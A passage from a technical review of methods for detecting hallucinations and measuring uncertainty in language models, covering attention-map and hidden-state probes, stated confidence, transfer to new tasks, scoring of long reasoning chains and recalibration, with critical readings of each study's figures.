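SAT Probe (Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) trains a classifier to predict errors from the model's attention to the words in the prompt that narrow down the answer. In "Name a Portuguese explorer who died in the Philippines", these constraint words are "Portuguese", "explorer" and "Philippines". If the model attends only weakly to one of them, its answer may not satisfy that constraint. The method is appealing because it can suggest which constraint the answer fails, as well as whether the answer is wrong. But someone has to identify the constraints first, and Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, an earlier version of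 the RAUQ paper, that SAT Probe did no better, or only slightly better, than its baselines.

Lookback Lens (Chuang and colleagues, 2024) is for models that work from a supplied text. For each head it computes

$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}},$$

where $A_{\text{context}}$ is the head's attention to the supplied text and $A_{\text{new}}$ is its attention to what the model has written so far. A head with 0.6 on the context and 0.2 on the new text has a ratio of 0.75. The hypothesis is that a model which stops looking at its source has started making things up. A linear classifier takes the ratios from all the heads and learns which ones matter. This avoids the problem with averaging attention over a long passage, where the values become too small to have any effect.

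LapEigvals, from *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, treats each head's map as a graph, with tokens as points and attention weights as the links between them. It then takes the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix, a standard tool for describing how a network hangs together. As with the Attention Score, the matrix is triangular, so its eigenvalues are just its diagonal entries:

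$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{m-i+1}\sum_{j=i}^{m} a_{ji} - a_{ii},$$

where $a_{ji}$ is the attention from token $j$ to token $i$ in a text of $m$ tokens. This is the average attention that token $i$ gets from itself and all later tokens, minus the attention it gives itself. If a token gives itself 0.1 and the only two later tokens give it 0.5 and 0.6, its eigenvalue is 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.3. High values belong to tokens that the rest of the text keeps going back to. The classifier gets the largest few from every head.

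TOHA (Bazarova and colleagues, 2025) also treats attention maps as graphs, but it compares the prompt's part of the graph with the answer's. Roughly, its score is high when the answer's tokens are only loosely connected to the prompt's. Like Lookback Lens, it is based on the idea that a sound answer depends on its source text.

All four score a whole answer or passage, which is of limited use when three of the thirty claims in a biography are false. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* trains an "uncertainty head" to score single claims. This is a small network added to the language model, not one of its attention heads. The uncertainty head uses the token probabilities in a claim and the attention from each token to the few before it to estimate whether the claim is false. The language model stays unchanged, so adding the detector can't make its answers worse.

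### Learning how doubt carries over

The previous attempts to pass doubt from one token to the next relied on formulas that someone had to guess. Vazhentsev and colleagues use a simplified case to explain why guessing is hard. Suppose each token is either true or false and depends only on the one before. The chance that token $i$ is true is then

$$P(T_i) = P(T_i \mid T_{i-1})\,P(T_{i-1}) + P(T_i \mid F_{i-1})\,\big(1 - P(T_{i-1})\big),$$

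where $T$ stands for true and $F$ for false. In this simplified picture, the token probability supplies $P(T_i \mid T_{i-1})$, because the model continues the text as if everything written so far were right. The earlier steps supply $P(T_{i-1})$. Nothing in the output gives $P(T_i \mid F_{i-1})$, the chance that a token is true even though the one before it is false.

In the sentence about a woman born in Lyon, on the Rhône, in 1941, "Lyon" has a probability of 0.4 and "Rhône" 0.98. If the missing term for the river is 0.05, the chance that "Rhône" is true is 0.98 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6, or 0.42. The year hardly depends on the town, so its missing term might be 0.95. If its token probability is also 0.98, its chance of being true is 0.96. The two tokens have the same probability, but their chances of being true differ by more than 0.5.

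Trainable Attention-based Dependency (TAD) learns from data how confidence in a token depends on confidence in the tokens before it. For each token, a linear regression predicts confidence from the token probabilities, the confidence scores already computed for the ten preceding tokens, and the attention weights to those ten tokens from every head in every layer. With Llama 3.1 8B, that means 10,240 attention weights per token. Because the confidence scores are both inputs and outputs, training takes two rounds. The first fits a model on probabilities alone, and the second uses that model's predictions as the earlier confidence scores. The confidence of an answer is usually the mean over its tokens.

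TAD's training labels don't quite match the theory. Vazhentsev and colleagues have no labels for individual tokens, so they give every token the quality score of the whole answer as its target. In a wrong answer, "the" has the same target as the wrong name. TAD therefore learns which tokens tend to appear in bad answers, which is related to but not the same as the chance that each token is true.

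Detectors trained on attention maps and hidden states work well on data like their training data. The table gives the mean PRR over eleven question-answering, summarization and translation datasets, for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Sheeps and SAPLMA are detectors that take hidden states as input.

| Score | Trained? | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAD | yes | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
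| Lookback Lens | yes | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Sheeps | yes | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| SAPLMA | yes | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Sequence probability | no | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Mean token entropy | no | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Semantic entropy | no | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

TAD's lead of about 0.2 over the simple scores is far larger than the 0.027 by which RAUQ beat length-normalised probability. Labels explain some of the difference, but probably not all. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained TAD on probabilities and earlier confidences without attention, it usually did worse than a version trained on attention without token probabilities. Both versions had the same labels, so this comparison is better evidence for the value of internals than the table is. Using attention and probabilities together gave small, consistent gains over attention alone.

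Attention weights may not be uniquely useful. Integrated gradients performed as well as attention in RAUQ and about as well in TAD, where using both together gave no improvement.

### The attention divergence probe

A simpler detector asks only how concentrated each head's attention is. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between a head's attention weights and a uniform distribution over the same $T$ tokens:

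$$D = \sum_{j=1}^{T} a_j \log \frac{a_j}{1/T} = \log T - H(a),$$

where $H(a)$ is the entropy of the weights. The divergence is 0 if the head spreads its attention evenly and $\log T$ if all of it goes to one token. Averaging over the tokens of the answer gives one number per head.

These numbers go into a logistic regression with a lasso penalty on the total size of its weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. The regression then uses the remaining subset of heads to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. Here are the AUROCs on trivia questions, multiple-choice questions about misconceptions (TruthfulQA), questions that require combining facts from several passages (HotpotQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

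| Questions | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| HotpotQA | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

These results are good for such a simple feature, but several are weaker evidence than they look. The TruthfulQA sample has fewer than 300 questions (the paper gives both 216 and 272), and Llama 3.2 3B has 672 heads, so the regression had more features than examples. Calibration on TruthfulQA was also poor, with an ECE of 0.20 to 0.22, compared with 0.04 to 0.10 on the other sets. On TriviaQA, Llama and Mistral have identical AUROC, accuracy, ECE and margins of error, which suggests a copying mistake.

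The comparisons with other methods aren't like for like, either. On HotpotQA with Mistral 7B, van Dijk's probe has an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.71 for TOHA, 0.70 for semantic entropy and 0.55 for perplexity. But the numbers for the other methods come from the TOHA paper, not from the same answers with the same grading, and semantic entropy and perplexity used no labels. The comparison with LapEigvals also uses borrowed figures. On TriviaQA, the probe has 0.835, LapEigvals 0.836 and a plain hidden-state probe 0.850. Neither comparison includes a classifier trained on token probabilities with the same labels. Moslonka and colleagues reached 0.82 to 0.86 on TriviaQA with such a classifier on other models, a range that includes all three of the TriviaQA scores above.

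Another problem with the formula is that its value grows with the length of the text even when the head's behavior doesn't change. Suppose a head always divides its attention evenly among four tokens. Its entropy is $\log 4$, or 1.39, whatever the length of the text. With 50 tokens, the divergence is 3.91 − 1.39 = 2.53. With 200 tokens, it is 5.30 − 1.39 = 3.91, an increase of more than half. For a head that puts all its attention on the first token, as heads with attention sinks nearly do, the divergence is $\log T$.

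How much this matters depends on the dataset. On TriviaQA, van Dijk found that answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.36, or 0.64 if longer answers count as less trustworthy. Length could therefore explain some of the 0.84, but not all of it. On TruthfulQA, a question with more options has a longer prompt and is harder to guess correctly, so $\log T$ gives some indication of difficulty. On GSM8K, each solution had to fit in 256 tokens. If Qwen3 4B tends to write long solutions, some of its errors may be solutions that were cut off, which a feature that includes length would easily detect. This might explain why the AUROC is so much higher for Qwen3 4B than for the other models, but van Dijk checked length only on TriviaQA. Adding $\log T$ to the regression as a separate feature, or comparing answers of equal length, would show how much of the AUROC is due to length.

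The other checks used a run of Llama on TriviaQA in which the probe's AUROC was 0.858. Removing the 50 heads with the largest weights raised it to 0.872. Removing the middle third of the layers lowered it to 0.844, the largest fall for any group of layers. Each change is weak evidence on its own, because both are smaller than the difference between this run and the 0.835 in the main results. Still, the probe clearly doesn't depend on a few heads. Van Dijk concludes that the signal is spread over many correlated heads, which is plausible, although a contribution from $\log T$ would also remain after removing any 50 heads.

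Much of the signal is present before the model writes anything. The feature had an AUROC of 0.767 when computed over the prompt alone, against 0.871 over the answer alone. The probe therefore seems to measure how hard a question is as well as whether an answer is right. Measuring difficulty is useful for deciding which questions to pass to a person, but less useful for choosing between two answers to the same question.

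The feature's meaning is also unclear. Van Dijk found that extremely concentrated attention was more common in wrong answers than in right ones, and suggests that the model may be focusing on misleading tokens. The original idea was that a model without the relevant knowledge can't identify the relevant tokens, so its attention should be diffuse. If both diffuse and concentrated attention can indicate an error, the theory predicts very little, and the regression has to learn the right direction for each head from the labels.

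### Reading hidden states

Attention weights show which tokens a model draws information from, and the hidden state holds what it has computed from them. The usual probe is again a logistic regression. It computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the hidden state at some layer and token, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. Training finds a direction in a space of several thousand dimensions along which right and wrong answers separate.

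An early version by Azaria and Mitchell, now known as SAPLMA, used a small neural network instead of a single direction. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) summarises its accuracy at telling true statements from false ones as 60–80%, including on topics outside its training data. SAPLMA was developed on statements that the researchers supplied, and judging a model's own answers is a different task, though many people took the results to mean that a model "knows" when a statement is false. In the TAD comparison, SAPLMA did worse than sequence probability on two of the three models, even with training data from the same source. Sheeps, which learns how to weight the tokens and combines several layers, did much better. So the hidden states may contain the information, but a probe can easily miss it.

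Probes can also be trained without anyone marking answers as right or wrong. Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues proposed in 2024, learn to predict a question's semantic entropy from a single hidden state. The researchers sample several answers to each training question, compute the semantic entropy, and train a linear probe to distinguish high-entropy questions from low-entropy ones. The trained probe needs only one pass per question. However, even a perfect probe would have the same weaknesses as semantic entropy, such as a low score for a wrong answer that the model repeats every time.

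A few neurons in the last layer directly affect the model's confidence. Stolfo and colleagues identified these entropy neurons in 2024. The neurons write into directions of the final hidden state to which the matrix that produces the logits has almost no response. They still affect the logits because the model rescales the hidden state to a standard size before applying the matrix. A large component in one of these directions therefore shrinks the other components, and the logits with them.

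Entropy neurons have an effect close to raising the temperature. If one doubles the length of the hidden state, the rescaling halves the logits, just as a temperature of 2 does, and the leading token's probability can fall from 0.84 to 0.63. Stolfo and colleagues interpret this as hedging, because a flatter distribution reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction during training. They also found neurons that push the distribution towards or away from overall word frequencies.

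Entropy neurons, for example, have effects that token probabilities don't fully reveal. A probability of 0.63 might mean that the candidates were already close, or that one was well ahead until rescaling flattened the distribution. A probe on the hidden state before rescaling could in principle distinguish the two. It is unclear whether the distinction helps to predict errors, and Kumaran and colleagues point out that the work on these neurons left open what activates them.

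### What stated confidence draws on

Kumaran and colleagues asked what determines the confidence a model states. They had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions, then showed it each question again with its own answer and asked it to pick one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". If the chosen level reflected only how probable the words of the answer had been, token probabilities should predict it well.

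Token log-probabilities explain little of the variance in a model's stated confidence. The mean log-probability of the answer explained 4.9% of the variance when the model stated its confidence in the same run, and 8.4% when it judged its answer in a separate run. Six summaries of the log-probabilities together, including the minimum and the values for the first and last tokens, explained 10.0%. Adding the hidden state at the line break right after the answer explained a further 38%. The exact share depends on how the regression is set up, and a related analysis with a tuned penalty put the total for that position at about 75%.

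These regressions are linear, so they will understate the connection if stated confidence rises steeply with log-probability and then levels off. But the gap is wide, and the researchers also have causal evidence. They took the average hidden state at the line break for high-confidence answers and subtracted the average for low-confidence ones. Adding this difference to the hidden state in new cases raised stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered stated confidence. Replacing the hidden state at the line break with one from another question moved stated confidence towards that of the other question. Neither intervention had a comparable effect when applied one token later.

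In that control, changing the later token's hidden state made no difference, even though a probe could also read the model's confidence from it. A successful probe is therefore evidence that information is present at a position, but not that the model uses it there.

The line break comes before the request for a confidence level, so the model must have formed some assessment of its answer without being asked. This is the best evidence that a model's internals contain a judgment separate from token probabilities. That judgment is not necessarily more accurate. The stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the mean log-probability. The hidden state mostly adds information about the confidence the model will state, and some of that may be bias. Kumaran and colleagues cite other work in which choosing an answer inflated a model's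 confidence in it.

### Whether earlier quantities are better

Liang and colleagues base a general argument for using a model's internal quantities on their ordering, which runs from component updates through hidden states and token probabilities to meanings. Each quantity determines the next. If $B$ is a function of $A$, a detector given $A$ can compute $B$ and then any score that can be computed from $B$. So in principle, reading an earlier quantity never loses information.

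Hidden states can contain information that token probabilities lack. Two hidden states that point the same way but differ in length give the same token probabilities, because the model rescales them. No formula based on those probabilities can tell the two states apart, even if one tends to come with right answers and the other with wrong ones. The lost information matters only if it is relevant to what the detector is trying to predict. Whether a model wrote "10 cents" or "$0.10", for example, is irrelevant to whether the price is right.

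This argument is incomplete, because it also implies that the prompt is the best place to look for errors. With greedy decoding and a fixed model, the prompt determines every hidden state, every probability and the answer. But a small classifier shouldn't be expected to get as much from the text of a question as from the state of a large model that has processed it, because the classifier would have to redo the model's work. The text contains the information, but not in a form the classifier can use. Each layer discards some information and makes some of the rest easier to read, so the best place to look depends on the classifier and on how many labelled examples it has. Liang and colleagues accept this, and distinguish the information available at a point from the information an estimator can use.

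They tested the usable part by training the same kind of probe on four sets of features, each containing the previous one. The smallest set describes the meanings of the greedy answer and 20 sampled answers. The next three add, in turn, token probabilities, hidden states and component updates. These are the AUROCs for predicting correctness, averaged over Qwen2.5 7B before and after instruction tuning and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam.

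| Features | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.879 | 0.908 | 0.787 |
| + token probabilities | 0.890 | 0.911 | 0.792 |
| + hidden states | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.793 |
| + component updates | 0.904 | 0.931 | 0.794 |

The averages rise at every step, as the argument predicts, but not by much. Hidden states add 0.011 to 0.017 on the open questions, and most of that comes from the instruction-tuned Qwen, for which they add 0.024 on TriviaQA and 0.036 on PopQA. The gains for the other two models are between 0.004 and 0.008. Liang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may change how information about correctness is spread across the hidden state, but the instruction-tuned Llama shows no such effect.

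Adding features sometimes made detection worse. For the instruction-tuned Qwen on PopQA, adding component updates lowered the AUROC from 0.965 to 0.960. A larger set of features can't contain less information, so the probe must have made worse use of it. When labelled answers are limited, extra features give a classifier more chances to find patterns that hold only by accident.

Every row includes 20 sampled answers, so the table shows how much internals add to sampling, not how well a single-pass detector does alone. A detector without the samples could gain more from hidden states, since they might supply some of the information that sampling provides. Liang and colleagues also found that hidden states helped most among answers given with high confidence, where token probabilities are least informative.

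In a further test, a probe that read only the part of the hidden state that barely affects the output predicted correctness well. But adding this part to the rest of the hidden state hardly improved the prediction. Both parts seem to contain much the same information about correctness, so the result is not good evidence of hidden knowledge.

Existing formulas never scored higher than a trained probe given the same kind of quantity, and they usually scored lower. The gap was largest for a simplified version of RAUQ that used one head per layer. In this experiment, training a probe on a quantity often mattered more than switching to one from earlier in the model's computation. This supports collecting labels, but it weakens the claim that output probabilities leave out a lot of information.

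### New tasks, new domains and new languages

A detector learns from labels on particular questions, and the patterns it learns may apply only to those questions. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested this by training each detector on several sets of questions and testing it on one left out. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table compares the mean PRR over five sets in this test with the result when each detector is trained on the same set it is tested on.

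| Score | Trained on the same set | Trained on other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Sheeps | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| TAD | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| SAPLMA | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Sequence probability (no training) | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Sheeps was the best of these on familiar questions but fell well below sequence probability on new ones, where SAPLMA became useless. TAD did best there, but its lead over sequence probability shrank from 0.14 to 0.015, and it did worse than sequence probability on two of the five datasets, MMLU and GSM8K. Collecting thousands of labels would therefore have helped almost nothing on a new kind of question.

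Changing the task hurt the detectors more. When trained on questions and tested on summaries and translations, all of them, including TAD, did significantly worse than sequence probability.

Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, trained logistic regressions on attention features to detect invented text in speech models' transcripts. One feature adapts the lookback ratio by comparing attention to the audio with attention to the text written so far. Others measure how spread out the attention is and whether its pattern over the audio stays the same from one step to the next. The last feature is based on their observation that attention normally moves along the recording as the model transcribes it, but can get stuck near the beginning when the model invents text.

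The detectors were trained on 40,000 recordings of parliamentary speech in English, German, French and Spanish. On new recordings from the same source, detectors using all the features reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.58 for Qwen-2-Audio and 0.69 for Voxtral-3B, compared with 0.49 and 0.44 for mean token entropy. On English telephone conversations, which are noisier, mean token entropy did better than these detectors, scoring 0.67 against 0.61 for Qwen-2-Audio and 0.59 against 0.55 for Voxtral-3B. A smaller Voxtral-3B detector, with 99 features instead of 3,840, reached 0.64 on the telephone conversations. It scored only 0.03 lower than the full detector on parliamentary speech, so most of the extra features had apparently been fitting that source.

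With Qwen-2-Audio, the detector's cut-off was certainly wrong for telephone calls, since it flagged 76% of the transcripts when about 21% contained hallucinations. Waldendorf and colleagues take its similar scores on telephone calls and parliamentary speech, both around 0.6, as a sign that the features still work and only the cut-off is wrong. But the scores aren't comparable, because the share of transcripts with hallucinations differs. A random ranking would score about 0.21 on telephone calls and 0.03 on parliamentary speech, so the similar scores suggest that the detector's ranking was also worse on telephone calls.

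Detectors trained on transcription mostly failed on translation, scoring 0.15 and 0.08, where guessing would score 0.05, and flagging more than 80% of all translations. Detectors trained on translations scored 0.44 on both models, compared with 0.25 and 0.17 for mean token entropy. So attention carries a signal in translation too, but a different one. Part of the failure may be due to the definition of an error, which changed from a mismatch with a reference transcript to a low score from an automatic translation grader.

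The heads that matter seem to differ as well. Of the 50 most informative heads for each feature, between 8% and 32% were the same for transcription and translation. Chance alone would give about 5%, so there is some overlap, though not enough to suggest a general set of "hallucination heads". van Dijk found something similar with text. No head was among those selected for all four sets of questions. (The finding that no head was shared by all three models means less, because a head's number is arbitrary. Head 5 in one model has nothing to do with head 5 in another, and a detector built on one model's heads can't simply be moved to a different model.)

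There is less evidence on new languages, because the speech detectors were trained on all four languages in their main test. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* reports more encouraging results for uncertainty heads, which kept working on new kinds of prompt and on languages missing from their training data. Scoring one claim at a time may help, because individual claims differ less between kinds of text than whole texts do.

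Formulas without trained weights avoid most of these problems, which is the main argument for RAUQ over TAD. But even a method with a single setting may need a different value when the task changes. In the earlier version of their paper, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues set RAUQ's balance between token probability and attention to 0 for summaries and 0.2 for everything else.

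## Which tokens to count in a long chain of reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of working before a short answer, and anyone scoring the result has to decide which tokens to count. The working usually determines the answer before the model writes it, so the answer's tokens can have high probabilities even when the answer is wrong. If the text ends with "24 − 5 = 19, so the answer is", the next token will be "19" with a probability close to one, even if the problem called for adding 5.

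The chance that the model gives answer $a$ to question $x$ is an average over every chain of reasoning $r$ it might have written:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r).$$

Suppose the model's reasoning arrives at 19 in 60% of attempts and at 29 in the other 40%, and the model then copies the result into its answer with probability 0.99. The answer's token probability is 0.99 in every attempt, but $p(19 \mid x)$ is only about 0.6. For short factual answers, sampling estimates a distribution that the model has largely computed already. This isn't true here, because the model never computes its distribution over final answers.

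A chain of reasoning often reaches its final answer well before it ends. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found the first step at which each of five reasoning models would have given its final answer if interrupted. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured how this affects uncertainty scores in models that answer questions about images. When Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned before answering the visual mathematics questions of MathVista, its accuracy rose from 64% to 70%, but the PRR of the answer's sequence probability fell from 0.43 to 0.22. For a version of the model trained to reason, the PRR was 0.01. Confidence rose for both right and wrong answers. The PRR of agreement among ten sampled answers rose from 0.35 to 0.68 with prompted reasoning.

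They also tested the cause directly by masking every mention of the final answer in 3,900 chains that contained it, then recomputing that answer's probability. The PRR rose from 0.14 to 0.48, almost the 0.50 that the model had without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. This is good evidence that the chain itself inflates the answer's probability. The results were less clear on MathVista, where masking random tokens did a lot of damage, presumably because it disrupted the calculations.

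### Answer tokens against the whole text

A natural response is to count the reasoning tokens too. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) averaged token probabilities over the answer alone and over everything the model wrote, using both arithmetic and geometric means. They tested these averages on three sets of arithmetic word problems: GSM8K, SVAMP, and GSMHard, which is much harder for these models. The table gives the ECE of the arithmetic means.

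| Model | GSM8K: answer | GSM8K: whole text | GSMHard: answer | GSMHard: whole text | SVAMP: answer | SVAMP: whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.169 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.218 | 0.124 | 0.725 | 0.636 | 0.175 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.304 | 0.253 | 0.637 | 0.588 | 0.244 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
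| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.062 | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.266 | 0.057 | 0.032 |

Using the whole text gives the lower error in all 15 pairings. With geometric means, it does so in 14, and the exception is Qwen3-8B-Thinking on SVAMP (0.033 against 0.028).

Ma and colleagues explain this by small differences that add up: many tokens can each be slightly less probable in a wrong solution, without any single token standing out. They plotted the running average of Llama-3.1-8B's token probabilities on GSM8K. The curves for correct and incorrect solutions start together, because many solutions open with the same phrases, then rise for correct solutions and fall for incorrect ones.

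The table has a simpler explanation, however. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and it equals that gap if the model is overconfident in every bin. For both Qwen models, the ECE of the answer-token score matches the share of wrong answers to within 0.001, because the score is effectively 1 for every answer. Any score that is somewhat lower on average will then have a lower ECE, whether or not it separates right answers from wrong ones. Reasoning can be worded in many ways, so its token probabilities average less than 1 for reasons unrelated to correctness.

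The whole-text score changes little when questions get harder and the model makes more errors. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy falls from 0.82 on GSM8K to 0.35 on GSMHard, and the ECE of its whole-text mean rises from 0.053 to 0.457. If the model is overconfident throughout GSMHard, its average confidence there is 0.35 + 0.457, or about 0.81. On GSM8K, the average must lie between 0.77 and 0.88. Confidence is therefore similar on both sets, and the low ECE on GSM8K may be partly a coincidence. Under the same assumption, Llama-3.2-3B's average confidence is 0.90, 0.89 and 0.89 on the three sets, although its accuracy ranges from 0.26 to 0.82.

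The comparison of the two means also fits this explanation. Ma and colleagues suggest that the geometric mean often does better because a few improbable steps, which may be mistakes, lower it more. The geometric mean is also never higher than the arithmetic mean, so it automatically reduces overconfidence. Its ECE is lower for all five models on GSMHard, where overconfidence is worst. On the two easier sets, its ECE is higher for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Thinking, whose arithmetic means were already close to their accuracy.

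The study's tables give no AUROC, but they include the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A constant confidence equal to Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K would score 0.824 × 0.176, or 0.145. The whole-text mean scores 0.131, so it separates right answers from wrong ones to some extent. For Qwen3-8B-Thinking the two scores are nearly equal, at 0.040 and 0.039, though that model makes few errors to detect.

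Ma and colleagues also tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network over several runs and measures how much the answer's probabilities change. It had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models, between 0.03 and 0.19, but it takes about five extra runs. They also used 100 labelled questions to choose the dropout rate for each model and dataset, while the other scores in the comparison were not tuned on labelled data.

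### Recalibrating with labelled answers

If the main fault is that a score sits too high, a few labels can fix it. Ma and colleagues used two standard methods. Platt scaling converts a confidence $c$ with a fitted logistic curve,

$$f(c) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\alpha z + \beta))}, \qquad z = \log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 0, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91. Temperature scaling, a related method used for the answer-token scores, divides the model's logits by a single fitted number.

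Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. For example, five answers sorted from lowest to highest score might be wrong, right, wrong, right, right, or 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The drop from 1 to 0 violates the assumption, so the method replaces those two values with their average, giving 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The result is a step function, which can follow a rising curve of any shape.

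Isotonic regression nearly erases the advantage of using the whole text. Averaged over the 15 pairings, it lowers the ECE from 0.193 to 0.037 for the whole-text mean and from 0.262 to 0.037 for the answer-token mean. On GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, the recalibrated answer-token mean has a Brier score of 0.134, only slightly worse than the whole-text mean's 0.131 before recalibration. In this case, tiny differences between answer-token probabilities near 1 still carried useful information, and recalibration used the labels to recover it.

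About 50 labelled examples produced most of the improvement in Llama-3.1-8B's answer-token mean. Harder questions needed fewer examples, because a random sample of them contains more mistakes to learn from. At this model's accuracy, 50 questions yield about 32 wrong answers on GSMHard and 9 on GSM8K. Ma and colleagues suggest choosing calibration examples that include more errors.

The conversions often fail to transfer. One fitted to Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K lowers the ECE on GSMHard by 0.209, but one fitted on GSMHard raises the ECE on GSM8K by 0.189. Isotonic regression failed worst when Ma and colleagues fitted it to Qwen3-4B on GSM8K and applied it to Llama on the same questions, which raised the ECE from 0.166 to 0.624. Qwen's answer scores are so close to 1 that the conversion apparently assigns low confidence to Llama's ordinary scores. The reported figures are exactly what would result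 if it gave every Llama answer a confidence of 0.20.

Temperature scaling did even worse in the same transfer. Its ECE was 0.824, which equals Llama's accuracy, so confidence must have been almost zero. The temperature fitted to Qwen was 3.9, compared with 1.8 for Llama. Dividing Llama's logits by 3.9 presumably spreads the probability over so much of the vocabulary that very little is left on the answer.

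On GSMHard, the isotonic conversion fitted to Qwen on GSM8K lowers Llama's ECE from 0.622 to 0.150, because it gives every answer a confidence of 0.20, which happens to be fairly close to Llama's accuracy of 0.35. A conversion can therefore look very successful by ECE alone even if it discards all the information in a score.

### Following attention back from the answer

Most tokens in a chain of reasoning have little effect on its result. UQAC, introduced in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025), is designed to find the tokens that matter more and use only those to approximate the sum over chains.

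The software starts from the answer tokens and examines the attention weights the model gave to earlier tokens when generating them. It reduces the weights of the ten most recent tokens, because models attend heavily to nearby tokens, sets the weight of the first token to zero, and rescales the rest. At each position, it keeps the 16 heads with the most concentrated attention and, for each earlier token, takes the largest weight from any of those heads. It adds these weights up over the answer tokens and selects at most three reasoning tokens, excluding stop words and, once the chain is long enough, tokens with little weight. It then repeats the procedure from the selected tokens, working backwards until it finds no new reasoning tokens.

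The resulting "attention chain" can still be long. UQAC keeps up to ten of its tokens, those whose final-layer vectors are most similar to the answer's. At each of these positions it considers any other token with a probability above 0.01, changing one position at a time. This gives a set $S$ of about seven versions of the shortened chain, including the original. The confidence is

$$\tilde{p}(a \mid x) = \sum_{r' \in S} p(a, r' \mid x),$$

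where $r'$ is one version of the selected tokens. The model never writes a second solution, but it does have to run again on the altered texts, which it can do in parallel.

Li and colleagues tested nine models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BBH). They sampled the answers so that half were correct. The figures are averages over the nine models.

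| Score | GSM8K: AUROC | GSM8K: ECE | MATH: AUROC | MATH: ECE | BBH: AUROC | BBH: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over answer | 0.609 | 0.494 | 0.742 | 0.481 | 0.650 | 0.446 |
| Mean over whole text | 0.611 | 0.419 | 0.690 | 0.415 | 0.593 | 0.426 |
| Sequence probability, whole text | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.790 | 0.500 | 0.636 | 0.453 |
| UQAC, original tokens only | 0.607 | 0.280 | 0.680 | 0.216 | 0.651 | 0.221 |
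| UQAC, summed over versions | 0.613 | 0.336 | 0.695 | 0.258 | 0.667 | 0.242 |
| Agreement of five samples | 0.664 | 0.289 | 0.795 | 0.158 | 0.795 | 0.316 |

The first two rows repeat Ma and colleagues' comparison and add a measure of discrimination. Scoring the whole text again gives better calibration (lower ECE) than scoring only the answer tokens on all three datasets, but it ranks answers no better on GSM8K and clearly worse on the other two.

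UQAC's advantage is also in calibration. On MATH, the plain mean over the answer has a higher AUROC than either version of UQAC. Half the answers are correct, so any method that lowers scores from 1 towards the middle will look well calibrated. Multiplying several probabilities does this; for example, ten tokens at 0.93 give a product of 0.48. Summing over alternative versions can only raise the score. It worsens the ECE on all three sets but slightly improves the AUROC.

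The sum also leaves out most of what it is meant to approximate, because UQAC keeps the later text fixed. If the model had written a different number halfway through, the later steps would usually have changed too, perhaps leading to another answer. In a test on three small models, Li and colleagues skipped the attention step and selected tokens by similarity alone. The AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.02, so attention seems to help only slightly.

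The sequence probability of the whole text has the highest AUROC of the single-pass scores in the table on GSM8K and MATH. Li and colleagues attribute this to length, since wrong solutions tend to be longer. The advantage disappears on BBH, where the lengths are more even.

### The weakest stretch

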